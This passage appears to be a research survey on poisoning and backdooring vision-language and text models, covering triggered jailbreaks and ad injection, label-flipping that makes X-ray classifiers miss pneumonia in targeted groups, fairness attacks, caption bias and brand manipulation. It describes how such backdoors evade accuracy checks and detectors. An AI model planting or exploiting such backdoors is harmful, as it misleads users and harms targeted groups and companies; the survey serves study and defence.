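Shadowcast has no trigger, so the poisoned model misdescribes the chosen subject whenever it comes up. *BackdoorVLM* tests backdoors and sorts the behaviors an attacker might plant behind a trigger into five categories. It tunes two models on 20,000 clean examples with a poison rate of about 1 percent. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL with two kinds of trigger: extra text in the user's question and a pattern blended across the whole picture.

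| Target | What the model does when the trigger appears | Success, text trigger | Success, picture trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | Refuses to answer, in set words | 99.9% | 64.3% |
| Malicious injection | Answers normally, then adds the attacker's text | 100% | 29.9% |
| Jailbreak | Drops its safety rules and helps with harmful requests | 100% | 69.0% |
| Concept substitution | Replaces one thing with another in an otherwise fluent answer | 77.5% | 36.3% |
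| Perceptual hijack | Describes a picture chosen by the attacker, whatever the user has uploaded | 99.0% | 72.2% |

Malicious injection is the target closest to advertising, and the benchmark lists promotional content as an example of what an attacker might add. A user who asked what was on a table might read "A bowl of soup and two spoons", followed by a recommendation for a brand of soup. The answer would be correct, so it would get full marks on an accuracy test. In the tests at a poison rate of about 1 percent, neither model added the injected text when the trigger was absent.

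Text triggers were much more dependable than picture triggers. The researchers also planted triggers that combined a phrase with a mark on the picture and were meant to work only when both were present. For refusals and promotional text, the phrase alone worked almost every time and the mark alone never did, because the models had linked the behaviour only to the words. Small patches and fine wave patterns also worked poorly at this poison rate. Nearly every method was least successful at making a model replace one concept with another. This kind of substitution includes misnaming a person or product, which can cause reputational harm. The best text trigger still achieved it more than three times in four.

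Most of these attacks pair a triggered picture or question with a false answer, so a reviewer who read the example could notice the mismatch. Guo and colleagues avoided this by keeping the original captions and using an image generator to redraw the most important part of each picture, so that its features carried traces of a picture with the trigger. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole photograph. On four models, the backdoor worked 84 to 88 percent of the time. One poisoned model described three people eating together as three dogs sitting around a dining table. An attacker could use such a backdoor to insult anyone whose photograph they had by adding the pattern before uploading it.

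Guo and colleagues use "clean-label" in its older, stricter sense, and so class Shadowcast, whose attacker writes the captions, as a dirty-label attack.

### An ordinary object as the trigger

An attacker who uses an unusual phrase or pattern as a trigger has to get it in front of users. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, avoided this problem by using an ordinary object as the trigger, so nobody has to alter a photograph or type anything unusual. In their first attack, the model describes pictures normally unless they contain a chosen object, such as a dog. When the object appears, the model adds the attacker's phrase to its caption, or answers a question with a wrong word such as "banana".

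The researchers trained a small program to score how strongly each picture shows the chosen concept. They added the phrase only to the text of pictures that scored above a threshold. They then tuned only the connector, giving the few poisoned examples extra weight so the model would learn the behaviour. On captioning tests with LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded 95.8 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. On a question-answering test, it succeeded 98.1 percent of the time with LLaVA-1.5 and 82.4 percent with an older model, BLIP-2.

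The attack was easier to detect than these numbers suggest. On COCO, the largest captioning dataset, the caption quality score fell from 137.8 for the clean model to 118.0, a drop that a builder with an unpoisoned version could detect. How often the behaviour appeared also depended heavily on the share of poisoned data. With "uniform" as the trigger, BLIP-2 showed the behaviour 16.7 percent of the time at a poison rate of 1 percent and 60 percent at 2 percent. Shen and colleagues write that control over when the behaviour appears still needs to be more precise.

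Their second attack makes a model misname something whose name never appears in its tuning data. They removed every example whose text contained the target word, such as "cat". During training they attached a temporary layer that represents recognisable concepts inside the model, suppressed the concepts most closely linked to the target word, and then discarded the layer. The finished model had the same structure as the original but described cats as dogs or left them out. On COCO, the target word disappeared in 98.9 percent of the cases where the clean model had used it. On the two smaller datasets, the figures were 70.5 and 34.1 percent.

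Shen and colleagues also ran this attack on the word "woman". Suppressing a single concept removed the word only 2.6 percent of the time, while suppressing 20 removed it 76.7 percent of the time. Because the first figure is so low, leaving the word out of the tuning data probably does little by itself, and the damage came from the changes inside the model.

Both attacks assume an attacker who controls the training as well as the data. Someone who only uploads captioned pictures to the web cannot choose how much weight a model's builder gives them or attach a temporary layer to the model. A more realistic attacker is a dishonest contractor, or someone who publishes a ready-tuned model for others to download. The second attack is closer to tampering with the model than to data poisoning.

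### Who meets the planted behaviour

With Shadowcast, anyone who asks about the chosen subject may get the planted answer, even if they don't know about the attack. When the model gives one politician's photograph another politician's name, it misleads people about both. The attacker needs pictures of the subject to imitate (a few dozen in the tests), which are much easier to find for a politician or a popular snack than for a private person. Because the attack doesn't depend on a secret signal, anyone, including the model's builder, can find the fault by testing the right subject, although standard benchmarks seldom cover it.

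A rare trigger keeps most users from seeing the poisoned output. Suppose a photo service receives a million pictures a day, and its model recommends a brand only when the question contains an odd phrase that the attacker chose. Ordinary customers would almost never see the recommendation. A rare trigger also suits an attacker who wants to embarrass the service, because the attacker only needs to upload one photograph and take a screenshot of an insulting description. The people in that photograph could be strangers to both the attacker and the service.

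A common trigger object would affect far more people than a rare one. If 2 percent of a million daily pictures contained a dog and the trigger worked every time, 20,000 answers a day would contain the attacker's text. These answers would go to dog owners or, if the trigger were a uniform, to the people who wear one and anyone who photographs them.

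## How poisoned data produces worse results for particular groups

The simplest way to make a model fail one group of people is to train it on wrong labels for that group and correct labels for everyone else. Suppose a hospital trains an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to images, to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Someone with access to the training labels changes many of the children's labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding" and leaves the adults' labels alone. The classifier then learns to treat signs of pneumonia as harmless in chests that look like a child's, but still recognises them in adults.

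Poisoning can make a model much worse for a small group while barely changing its overall accuracy. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show children with pneumonia, and poisoning makes the model miss 12 of them instead of 4, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points.

Most experiments on groups have used classifiers like this one, or models that read text or tables. These experiments show how poisoned data can single out a group, but a VLM that writes free text may behave differently.

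### Missed pneumonia in chest X-rays

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) ran this attack on the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge, a public set of 26,684 chest X-rays. They defined 17 groups: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. For each group in turn, they changed 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its pneumonia labels to "no finding". They trained a classifier on each version, using about 18,500 X-rays, and tested it on other X-rays with unaltered labels.

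The attack also poisoned the validation set, the data a builder holds back to check progress during training. Validation data usually comes from the same source as training data, so an attacker who reaches one will often reach the other. A builder who checked the poisoned model against this data would count many of its missed cases as correct answers.

The main outcome was the false negative rate. To compare groups, the researchers condensed each experiment into a vulnerability score, ν (the Greek letter nu). At each flipping rate r, they subtracted the false negative rate for all patients from the rate for the group, and then fitted an S-shaped curve to the differences:

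difference at r ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−α − νr))

Here α sets where the curve starts, and ν sets how steeply it rises as the attacker flips more labels. The group's results get worse relative to other patients' if ν is positive and better if it is negative. The curve only takes values between 0 and 1, whereas the difference between the group and other patients can be negative, so ν is more useful for ranking groups than for measuring harm. For example, a ν of 3.91 does not mean 3.91 percent more missed cases.

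The table gives ν for the group under attack, first on the RSNA test images and then on two outside collections, CheXpert and MIMIC.

| Targeted group | RSNA | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female patients | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Male patients | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Ages 0–20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Ages 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Ages 40–60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Ages 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

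The difference between the sexes did not hold across classifier designs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two other designs, male patients had the higher scores (4.31 against 3.70, and 5.48 against 3.46). The age pattern held for all three designs, with patients under 20 the most vulnerable and those aged 40–60 the least.

Group size may explain part of this, since 6 percent of the training images came from patients under 20 and 44 percent from those aged 40–60. Two alternative versions of the score fell sharply as groups got larger, but ν itself was not significantly related to size. Kulkarni and colleagues left patients over 80 out of their conclusions because the test set held only 50 of their X-rays. That group's ν was only 0.89 even though its false negative rate differed greatly from the overall rate, so the score can understate harm to a very small group.

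### Damage to neighbouring groups and other hospitals

The poisoning sometimes affected patients outside the target group. Flipping labels for patients aged 60–80 also raised the score of the 40–60 group, to 1.74. An attack on male patients under 20 gave them a ν of 3.16 and female patients of the same age 2.45. When the researchers targeted the young female patients, the attack instead harmed the young male patients, who had a ν of 1.99 against −0.18 for the intended targets. The result for the attack on young female patients is uncertain because the training data included only about 430 of them. A likely reason the harm spread is that the classifier relies on how a chest looks, not on the patient's record, and the chests of boys and girls look alike.

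The skew also appeared in the two outside collections, which hold 191,023 and 230,711 usable X-rays. Patients aged 60–80 had almost the same score in all three datasets, although they make up 23 percent of the RSNA images and about 40 percent of the others. A fault introduced through a dataset in which older patients are a minority could therefore affect a hospital that treats many of them.

The exception was patients under 20, whose disadvantage disappeared in both outside collections. Fewer than 1 percent of the X-rays in those collections come from that age group, and the researchers say that none come from children. An audit using such data would not have revealed that a model was missing pneumonia in children.

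### How hidden the damage is

Kulkarni and colleagues call the attack undetectable, and their results support this for certain checks. AUROC, a common measure, is the chance that a model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Flipping up to 75 percent of female patients' pneumonia labels did not significantly change their AUROC or the model's overall performance. But female patients' false negative rate rose significantly, as did their false omission rate, the share of patients the model clears who have pneumonia.

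Comparing error rates between groups can also fail to reveal the harm. Before the attack, the model missed a smaller share of cases among patients under 20 than among patients overall. With half of the under-20s' labels flipped, their false negative rate was still 4 points below the overall rate, and with three quarters flipped it was 5 points above. Somewhere between those two levels the rates match, and an auditor looking for a gap would find none, even though the model was missing more sick patients under 20 than it would have without the attack.

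Comparing the model with one trained on trusted labels would expose that loss. So would rereading the X-rays, because each flipped label is wrong. But wrong labels are common in medical datasets, partly because software often assigns the labels, so a reviewer who found a few might not suspect an attack. Errors clustered in one group and all in the same direction would be more suspicious, but a reviewer can look for that pattern only if the dataset records which group each patient belongs to.

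The researchers name several limitations. They attacked one group at a time, whereas a real attacker might target several. The training set was small, which by itself could make the model less reliable on outside data. They did not test race, ethnicity or insurance status.

### Removing the signal that identifies the group

Label flipping can single out a group only if the model can tell who belongs to it, and medical images can reveal this. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) studied lung CT scans that a pretrained model had converted into lists of 1,408 features. A simple classifier predicted patients' sex from these features with 99.4 percent accuracy, and a similar model estimated their age to within 2.7 years on average.

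The researchers then trained a small network to rewrite the features. They trained a second network to predict age and sex from the rewritten features, and trained the first to make those predictions less accurate while keeping the rest of the information. Afterwards the classifier identified sex only 64.7 percent of the time, and the average error in age rose to 4.2 years. Accuracy at predicting lung cancer within a year stayed at 98.6 percent.

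Next they repeated the label attack, flipping 0 to 100 percent of the lung cancer labels for male patients, then separately for female patients. They measured the gap between the sexes in the share of real cancers the model found. With the original features, the gap approached 1 as they flipped more of the men's labels, meaning the model found almost every cancer in one sex and almost none in the other. With the rewritten features, the gap never exceeded 0.046.

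A model can miss more cancers in both men and women even when the gap between them is small. If its features no longer separate men from women, false labels on men's scans could teach it to overlook the same signs in women. Zheng and colleagues report only the gap for the poisoned models, so their results don't rule this out. The 98.6 percent accuracy comes from unpoisoned labels, and accuracy is a poor measure of missed cancers when few patients have the disease.

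The method also requires a record of each patient's age and sex, and the researchers tested it on one kind of scan and one disease. It would be hard to use in a general VLM, because people expect a description of a photograph to mention whether it shows a man or a woman.

### Choosing the most damaging examples

Random label flipping wastes effort, because some examples influence a model far more than others. A separate line of research calculates which examples to add. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, described the task as one problem inside another. The builder trains on clean and poisoned data together and looks for the parameters θ that make the fewest errors. The attacker anticipates this and adjusts the poisoned examples P:

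choose P to maximise U(θ*), where θ* minimises the training error on clean data + P

U measures unfairness and grows as the model gives one group more unfavourable outcomes and the other more favourable ones. It is a proxy for disparate impact, which is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the other group's rate. If a model approves loans for 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio is 0.6. Under a US rule of thumb for employment, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination.

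Solans and colleagues tried the attack on 2,000 invented people and on COMPAS, a set of records for 6,167 offenders in Florida that researchers use to study predictions of re-arrest. The poison widened the gap between groups with a smaller loss of accuracy. It also worked when the attacker had no access to the real model and calculated the poison on a substitute. But once the poison exceeded about 20 percent of the data, this version of the attack became erratic and sometimes cut accuracy enough for the model's builder to notice. Poison designed for one simple kind of model also worked well on similar kinds, but much less well on decision trees.

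*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) added two methods. The influence attack has a setting that shifts the damage between accuracy and fairness. The anchoring attack doesn't need the calculation that the influence attack uses. It adds a false record that closely matches a real one from the same group but has the opposite outcome. For example, it adds a near-copy of a woman with good credit and labels the copy as having bad credit. Both attacks widened the gap between men and women on three small datasets.

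Both teams also tested an attack designed only to lower accuracy, and it had little effect on fairness between groups on these datasets.

Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might poison a government agency's model to make it look unfair and so discredit the agency. This attacker would want the skew to be noticed, whereas someone poisoning a model to get favourable loan decisions would want it to stay hidden.

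Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, proved that enough poison can make a simple classifier decide by group alone. Their proof concerns naive Bayes, which gives each possible outcome a score and picks the higher one:

score(outcome) = P(outcome) × P(group | outcome) × P(other details | outcome)

Each poisoned record pairs a member of the favoured group with the good outcome, or a member of the other group with the bad one. The attacker adds records until the two outcomes are equally common, so P(outcome) no longer favours either. The records' other details are chosen at random, so they don't help predict the outcome either. As the attacker adds records, the link between group and outcome grows stronger until it decides every case.

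Chan and Tong's proof assumes unlimited poison, and their main comparison adds as many poisoned records as there are clean ones. Accuracy fell by 4 to 42 percentage points, and by more than 18 points in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. Most builders would notice a loss of that size, although Chan and Tong present the attack as one that preserves performance. The attack did produce extreme unfairness, with the fairness gap reaching its maximum of 1 in four of the 12 combinations.

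Judging by these three studies, label flipping looks like a lower limit on the harm a careful attacker could do. All three used simple models and tables of at most a few thousand rows, with a column recording each person's group. Photographs have no such column, and none of the studies tested whether the calculations still work when a model must infer the group from pixels.

### Unfair only when the trigger appears

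Testing a model on enough members of a group can reveal whether it is always unfair to that group. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) describes text classifiers that pass such tests and discriminate only when a trigger appears. In the main example, a model that screens online comments for abuse correctly handles comments without the trigger, whichever group they concern. When a toxic comment about Jewish people contains the trigger words, the model usually labels it harmless, but it still blocks most toxic comments about the other group in the example that contain the same words.

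An ordinary backdoor cannot target one group, because it affects everyone. Even when the researchers put the trigger only into examples about the target group, the backdoor worked 97.6 percent of the time on that group and 97.4 percent on the other, because the model had linked the false label to the trigger and ignored the group. They then added examples about the other group that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels, so that the model had to consider both the trigger and the group. The success rate fell to 24.4 percent on the other group, but it also fell to 79.5 percent on the target group. Choosing better trigger words with the help of a substitute model raised the target group's rate to 91.1 percent.

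The comparison below is for one classifier, RoBERTa, with 15 percent of the training data poisoned.

| Attack | Accuracy, no trigger | Gap between groups, no trigger | Success on target group, with trigger | Success on other group, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 2.7 points | – | – |
| Wrong labels for the target group | 71.2% | 75.8 points | – | – |
| Ordinary backdoor | 88.7% | 3.9 points | 98.1% | 97.9% |
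| BadFair | 88.4% | 3.2 points | 91.1% | 21.8% |

Plain label flipping was easy to see in the comment data but hard to see in the X-ray experiment. This is probably because the comments concerned only two groups, so the targeted group made up a large part of the data and its errors lowered the overall score. In the X-ray set, even flipping every pneumonia label among the under-20s would have changed fewer than 6 percent of all labels.

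Across all their datasets and models, Xue and colleagues report that BadFair had an average success rate of 88.7 percent against the target group, with a 1.2 percent loss of accuracy. Two programs that search for backdoors correctly sorted 94 to 99 percent of models with ordinary backdoors, but only 54 and 58 percent with BadFair, when guessing would score 50. A version that searched group by group reached 70 percent on a test of 20 models, but it would help only a defender who knew which groups to examine. The attack's main weakness is that it requires poisoning a large share of the training data. A poison rate of 15 percent is plausible for a small dataset from a dishonest supplier, but not for billions of web pictures.

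*Anchoring Bias* (2026) extends the idea to models that take both pictures and text. The attack's trigger is split between the image and the text, and when both parts appear, the model gives wrong answers for the targeted group while performing well overall. Builders often keep training a model on new tasks, which tends to wear away ordinary backdoors, but this one persists. The study defines unfairness as a difference in accuracy between groups, so the targeted group's wrong answers may or may not be insulting.

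### Captions do the work of labels

The web images used to train a VLM come with captions instead of explicit labels such as "pneumonia" or "toxic", so every word in a caption acts as a weak label for everyone in the picture. If captions containing the word "thief" mostly accompany photographs of men from one ethnic group, contrastive pretraining pulls the features of that word and those faces together, even if every caption is true.

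Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured this link in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, a study of the dataset behind many open CLIP models. Their software found people in the pictures and assigned a perceived gender and a perceived race or ethnicity to nearly 200 million of them, though it marked many as unclear. On race and ethnicity, the software agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other, and the raters often disagreed.

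The researchers then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with these words 57 percent more often than their share of the dataset would predict. People the software labelled Black appeared 51 percent more often, and those it labelled Middle Eastern 206 percent more often, while white and East Asian people each appeared 22 percent less often. Among captions with any emotional tone, 40 percent of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest share of any group.

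To find out whether models absorb such patterns, Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women among the pictures whose captions contained it, using only pictures that showed one gender. They compared this with the model's own leaning:

leaning(word) = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / spread of all the similarities

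A straight line fitted to the data predicted 57 to 71 percent of the variation between words in CLIP's gender leaning, depending on which photographs the researchers used for the test. The figure was about 64 percent for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose leaning the researchers measured by counting the women in the generated pictures. They summarise these results as 60 to 70 percent of gender bias. This range measures how well the captions predict which words lean towards men or women, and by how much, not the share of a model's biased answers that come from its captions.

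The equivalent test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not white. An earlier audit, *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), found that CLIP returned mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men for the word "terrorist". The audit traced examples of such stereotypes to a large dataset used to train CLIP models.

As far as anyone knows, nobody planted these patterns, so they are ordinary bias. But an attacker could create similar ones by adding image-caption pairs that change how often a word and a group appear together. The number of pairs needed depends on how common the word is. Suppose women appear in half of the 100,000 pictures captioned with some job title. Raising their share to 60 percent would take 25,000 extra pictures of women. For a title with only 1,000 pictures, also half women, it would take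 250. Rare words and small groups are therefore more vulnerable.

A reviewer who checked the altered image-caption pairs one at a time would find real photographs with accurate captions. Only a count across the dataset would reveal the change. It is less certain that the change would affect the model. Girrbach and colleagues studied existing models, so they established a correlation. Proving cause would require training the same model twice, once on the original captions and once on the altered ones.

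### Unfavourable descriptions of a group

A brief literature search in late 2026 found no experiment in which poisoned training data made a VLM describe a demographic group unfavourably, though one may exist. The closest VLM experiments each differ in one respect. Xu and colleagues used poisoned data alone but did not target a demographic group, and the attack by Guo and colleagues produced insults about people in general. Shen and colleagues suppressed the word "woman" by interfering with the training itself, and Briglia and colleagues altered the model file.

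The closest evidence comes from text models. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned chatbots on ordinary instructions plus a few examples in which a question in African American Vernacular English received a toxic, stereotyped reply. They asked the models the same questions in that dialect and in Standard American English, and scored the replies for toxicity with an automatic classifier.

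For a model with 1 billion parameters, 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones raised the score from 0.6 to 66.1 on questions in the dialect, and from 0.3 to 7.4 on the standard versions. The results were inconsistent, however. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 16.6 on dialect questions with 50 poisoned examples but only 2.4 with 200, below its unpoisoned score of 5.3. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but their figures support this at some poison rates and contradict it at others.

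They also used GPT-4o to check the replies for ten racial stereotypes, because a reply can be polite and still demeaning. It flagged stereotypes in 72 percent of the 3-billion-parameter model's replies at a poison rate of 5 percent. This measure is harder to interpret because another model, Mistral, scored 36 percent at poison rates of both 0.1 percent and 5 percent, and its results table gives no figure for the unpoisoned model. Much of the stereotyping may have been present before the attack, or GPT-4o may have flagged stereotypes too readily.

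The poisoned models also answered some hostile prompts with racial slurs that appeared nowhere in the poisoned examples, whereas the unpoisoned models refused. The researchers infer that the poison weakened the models' safeguards and brought out prejudice learned in earlier training. VLMs contain language models of the same kind, so a similar attack might work on them, using a person's appearance instead of dialect as the signal.

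## How a model can be made to favour or disparage a brand

An attacker who can bias a model against a group of people might also bias it for or against a company. Suppose someone photographs a kettle made by company A and uploads the picture to a poisoned VLM. The model could misidentify the kettle as company B's, identify it correctly but add an advertisement for B, or describe it as flimsy, a claim nobody can check against the photograph. If the user asks which kettle to buy, the model could list B's first.

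These four outcomes (a wrong name, added promotion, a changed tone and a changed ranking) need separate tests. A program that only checked whether the answer contained the correct brand name would miss both added promotion and an insulting tone. A literature search in late 2026 found direct tests on VLMs only for added promotion. For the other three, the nearest evidence comes from text models, from VLMs whose files researchers had altered, and from poisoned VLMs that misdescribed things other than brands.

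### What models associate with brands before any attack

Models treat brands unevenly even when nobody has tampered with them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, showed four vision-language models symbol-only logos, such as the Nike swoosh. The models reported text that wasn't there, typically the brand's name, in 53 to 66 percent of these logos. Shown McDonald's golden arches without letters, they answered "McDonald's" and often stated that the word was visible. Telling them to report only text they could read did not help. They were right at least 99.5 percent of the time on logos made of words, so poor reading does not explain the error.

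In the open model LLaVA-1.6, some false reports of text were traced to the connector, which converts image patches into input for the language model. Setting 32 of the numbers in each converted patch to zero reduced false reports by 29.6 percentage points and accuracy on real text by 3.2 points. Zeroing 32 numbers chosen at random had almost no effect. Builders train the connector during instruction tuning, so poisoned instruction data could affect the part of the model that links a logo to a name.

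Logos can also affect the tone of a model's descriptions. The models associated Louis Vuitton with luxury, McDonald's with affordability and Nike with athletics. Li and colleagues warn that an imitation of Chanel's emblem might lead a model to describe a scene in a "premium" tone. These observations come from a few examples, so they don't show how often the tone changes or by how much.

For *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues made 207 pictures of cars and shoes with slightly altered versions of familiar logos, such as an Adidas shoe with four stripes instead of three, and asked five models from 2025 to count the stripes, circles or other elements. The models had counted perfectly on unaltered logos, but on the altered ones they were right 17.57 percent of the time for shoes and 0.44 percent for cars, where the logo often takes up less of the picture. Across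 all the study's subjects, which also included animals and flags, about three quarters of the answers matched the familiar version.

Removing the background raised accuracy across those subjects from 17.05 to 38.14 percent, so the background had contributed to the familiar answers. Asking the models to double-check barely helped. In a related test on animals with an extra leg, the vision encoders' features were enough to give the right count 95.26 percent of the time. Vo and colleagues therefore suspect that the language model overrides the encoder's information.

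Counterfeit goods often have slightly wrong logos. If the sole falls off a fake shoe with four stripes instead of three and its owner uploads a photograph, a model may attribute the defect to Adidas. The company would suffer the same harm as if an attacker had planted the error.

### Where recommendations come from

A model that recognises a brand does not necessarily recommend it. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 text models about 42 product categories. The models most often answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked for a recommendation and then a single pick. The most common answer changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories, mostly from a market leader to a smaller or more specialist brand, such as from Chrome to Firefox or from Walmart to Aldi.

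Some models also favoured their maker's products. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92 percent of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models did so in 15 percent. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

To find out at which stage of training such preferences form, Parikh examined three open models whose makers publish a copy after each stage. He gave every copy the same short lists of brands and measured the probability of each choice. The first copies, trained only to continue text, already linked the recommended brands with advice. Instruction tuning had little effect on the choice. Preference training raised the recommended brand's share against the market leader by 11 to 24 percentage points.

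The preference data hardly mentioned these brands. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used for one of the models, looking for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The better answer led with the recommended brand in only three of them. He suspects that the preferences come from the AI models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o had rated the data for one model, Tulu 3, and preference training moved Tulu 3's choices towards GPT-4o's favourites by 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 14. This only partly supports his explanation, because he had to query a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. The answers that another of the three models actually wrote changed at a later stage of training.

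These findings make poisoned brand data harder to find. Ordinary training can move a brand's share of recommendations by 10 or 20 points, so a change of that size between two versions of a model is weak evidence of an attack. Searching the training data for the brand's name could miss the cause. Web access may not remove the preference, since Claude Opus 5.5 answered from memory in all 42 categories of a spot check even though it could search the web.

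An attacker would find it much harder to promote a brand that the model has never encountered, such as a new company's. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three text models lists of ten products that differed only in brand name. One brand on each list was real, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were invented. A model with no preference would recommend the real one about 10 percent of the time, but these models did so in all 670 trials. An attacker would therefore have nothing to gain by promoting the only familiar brand on such a list. Parikh's models did favour other brands over market leaders, but those brands were already familiar to them.

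### Naming the wrong brand

Poisoned training images have caused vision-language models (VLMs) to mistake one politician for another in photographs and to confuse two dashboard warning lights. The same technique would probably work on products, but this is an inference.

In the clearest case of a misnamed brand, Briglia and colleagues altered model files rather than training data, so that the word "car" pushed answers towards BMW. They tested two VLMs on 7,517 photographs of other makes. When the question contained the word, LLaVA-1.5 named BMW in 99.8 percent of cases and Qwen3-VL in 99.1 percent. Without it, both identified cars as accurately as the original models.

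The researchers present this as a way to advertise BMW, but it could also damage the company. People upload photographs of rusting and crashed cars as well as new ones, and the altered model would label those as BMWs too.

The success rate can also mislead, because it counted any answer that contained "BMW" and omitted the true make, even if the answer was nonsense. When the researchers strengthened the change, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 99.1 to 100 percent, but its answers became incoherent. LLaVA-1.5's score fell to zero under the strongest version. Testers therefore need to read a sample of the answers as well.

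The wording of test questions matters just as much. A tester who asked "What is the brand of this vehicle?" would see normal answers, because the question doesn't contain "car". This is also why standard accuracy scores did not change. A useful test would ask about the same photograph in several everyday wordings and compare the answers.

### Adding promotion

The direct evidence from VLMs concerns advertisements. *Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* describes an attack that makes a model insert a promotional slogan whenever its answer concerns an object the attacker has chosen, with no special phrase or mark needed to trigger it. The researchers built the poisoned dataset with GPT-4 Vision, a commercial VLM, and tested the attack on five VLMs with three objects and two kinds of slogan. They report that the models inserted the slogans effectively and remained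 useful otherwise.

Because a slogan can read like an interruption in a description, the researchers changed the tuning procedure as well as the data to make the advertisement follow more naturally from the rest of the answer. Their attack requires control of the training, so the results don't show what someone who can only contribute examples could achieve. *BackdoorVLM* comes closer to that case, because it plants its added text through poisoned examples in which a fixed string follows the normal answer.

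In *Hidden Ads*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that inserts an advertisement when a user uploads a picture of a chosen subject, such as food, and asks for a recommendation. Customers ordinarily do both while shopping, without prompting from the attacker. A tester who uploaded the same pictures but asked only for descriptions would probably miss the advertisements.

When a user asks for recommendations, adding an advertisement to the reply is similar to changing the ranking. However, a user can recognise a slogan and discount it, while a list with one company moved to the top looks like any other list. The two therefore need different measurements, even when they benefit the same company.

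Much of the other work on planted branding concerns image generators, which draw pictures from a written prompt. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) reports a test on the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 100,000 captioned pictures and 500 poisoned examples. The poisoned examples were pictures of Pepsi captioned only as "cola", so a reviewer would have found every caption true. Early in training, prompts for cola produced unbranded drinks. After the third pass through the data, most of the generated pictures contained a logo similar to Pepsi's, though the paper gives no exact rate.

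*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) planted a less obvious association, making an image generator add a Nike logo when the prompt contained the word "boy". The picture still showed everything the user had asked for, with the logo on the clothing. An attacker could also use the logo to recognise the poisoned model on a website where people vote between pictures from two unnamed generators, and vote for it to help it reach more users.

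In March 2025, other researchers made an image generator add logos without a trigger word. They blended a logo into existing training pictures so that it looked like part of each scene. The generator learned the repeated pattern and reproduced the logo even when the prompt mentioned no brand. A company might welcome its logo in a picture of a sports field but object to it in a picture of a riot.

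This method probably would not make a VLM write the brand's name. A VLM learns what to say from its training text, unlike an image generator, which learns to reproduce the pictures. If the captions never mention the logo, the VLM has no examples of naming it. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) targeted newer systems that generate both images and text. Its poisoned examples paired a picture containing a symbol with a sentence promoting a brand or a political view, and were meant to make a trigger produce the planted picture and the matching text together.

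### Changing the tone

The strongest evidence that poisoned data can change the tone towards a company comes from a text model. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, wanted the model to behave as if a hidden instruction accompanied every question on a chosen topic:

answer(x) = reply to (x + hidden instruction), if question x concerns the topic

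answer(x) = reply to x, otherwise

A separate language model, instructed to be subtly more negative or more positive, answered questions about the topic. The questions and slanted answers were then added to the tuning data without the instruction, so the target model learned the slant from the answers alone.

The target was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. Of its 52,000 tuning examples, 520 (1 percent) were poisoned. Each run steered the model's answers on one topic in one direction, positive or negative. The researchers wrote 200 new questions on each topic and had ChatGPT rate the tone of the answers.

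| Topic | Negative answers, before → after negative poisoning | Positive answers, before → after positive poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6% → 72% | 82% → 97% |
| Joe Biden | 0% → 44.5% | 82.5% → 93% |
| Abortion | 10% → 32% | 35.5% → 73% |

OpenAI was the easiest of the three topics to disparage. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because it was a relatively new subject in 2023, so the model's earlier training included less text about it. If they are right, young companies are easier targets than old ones, but the experiment covered only three topics, one of them a company, and cannot confirm this. Planted praise changed the answers about OpenAI much less, because 82 percent were already positive. A rival who planted criticism would therefore change more answers than a company that planted praise of itself.

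Comparison runs indicate that the slant caused the change. When the researchers added the same questions about OpenAI with ordinary answers, 4 percent of the model's replies were negative, slightly below the original rate. Another attack, which paired slanted answers with randomly chosen questions, produced negative replies 34.5 percent of the time, less than half the rate for slanted answers to questions about OpenAI.

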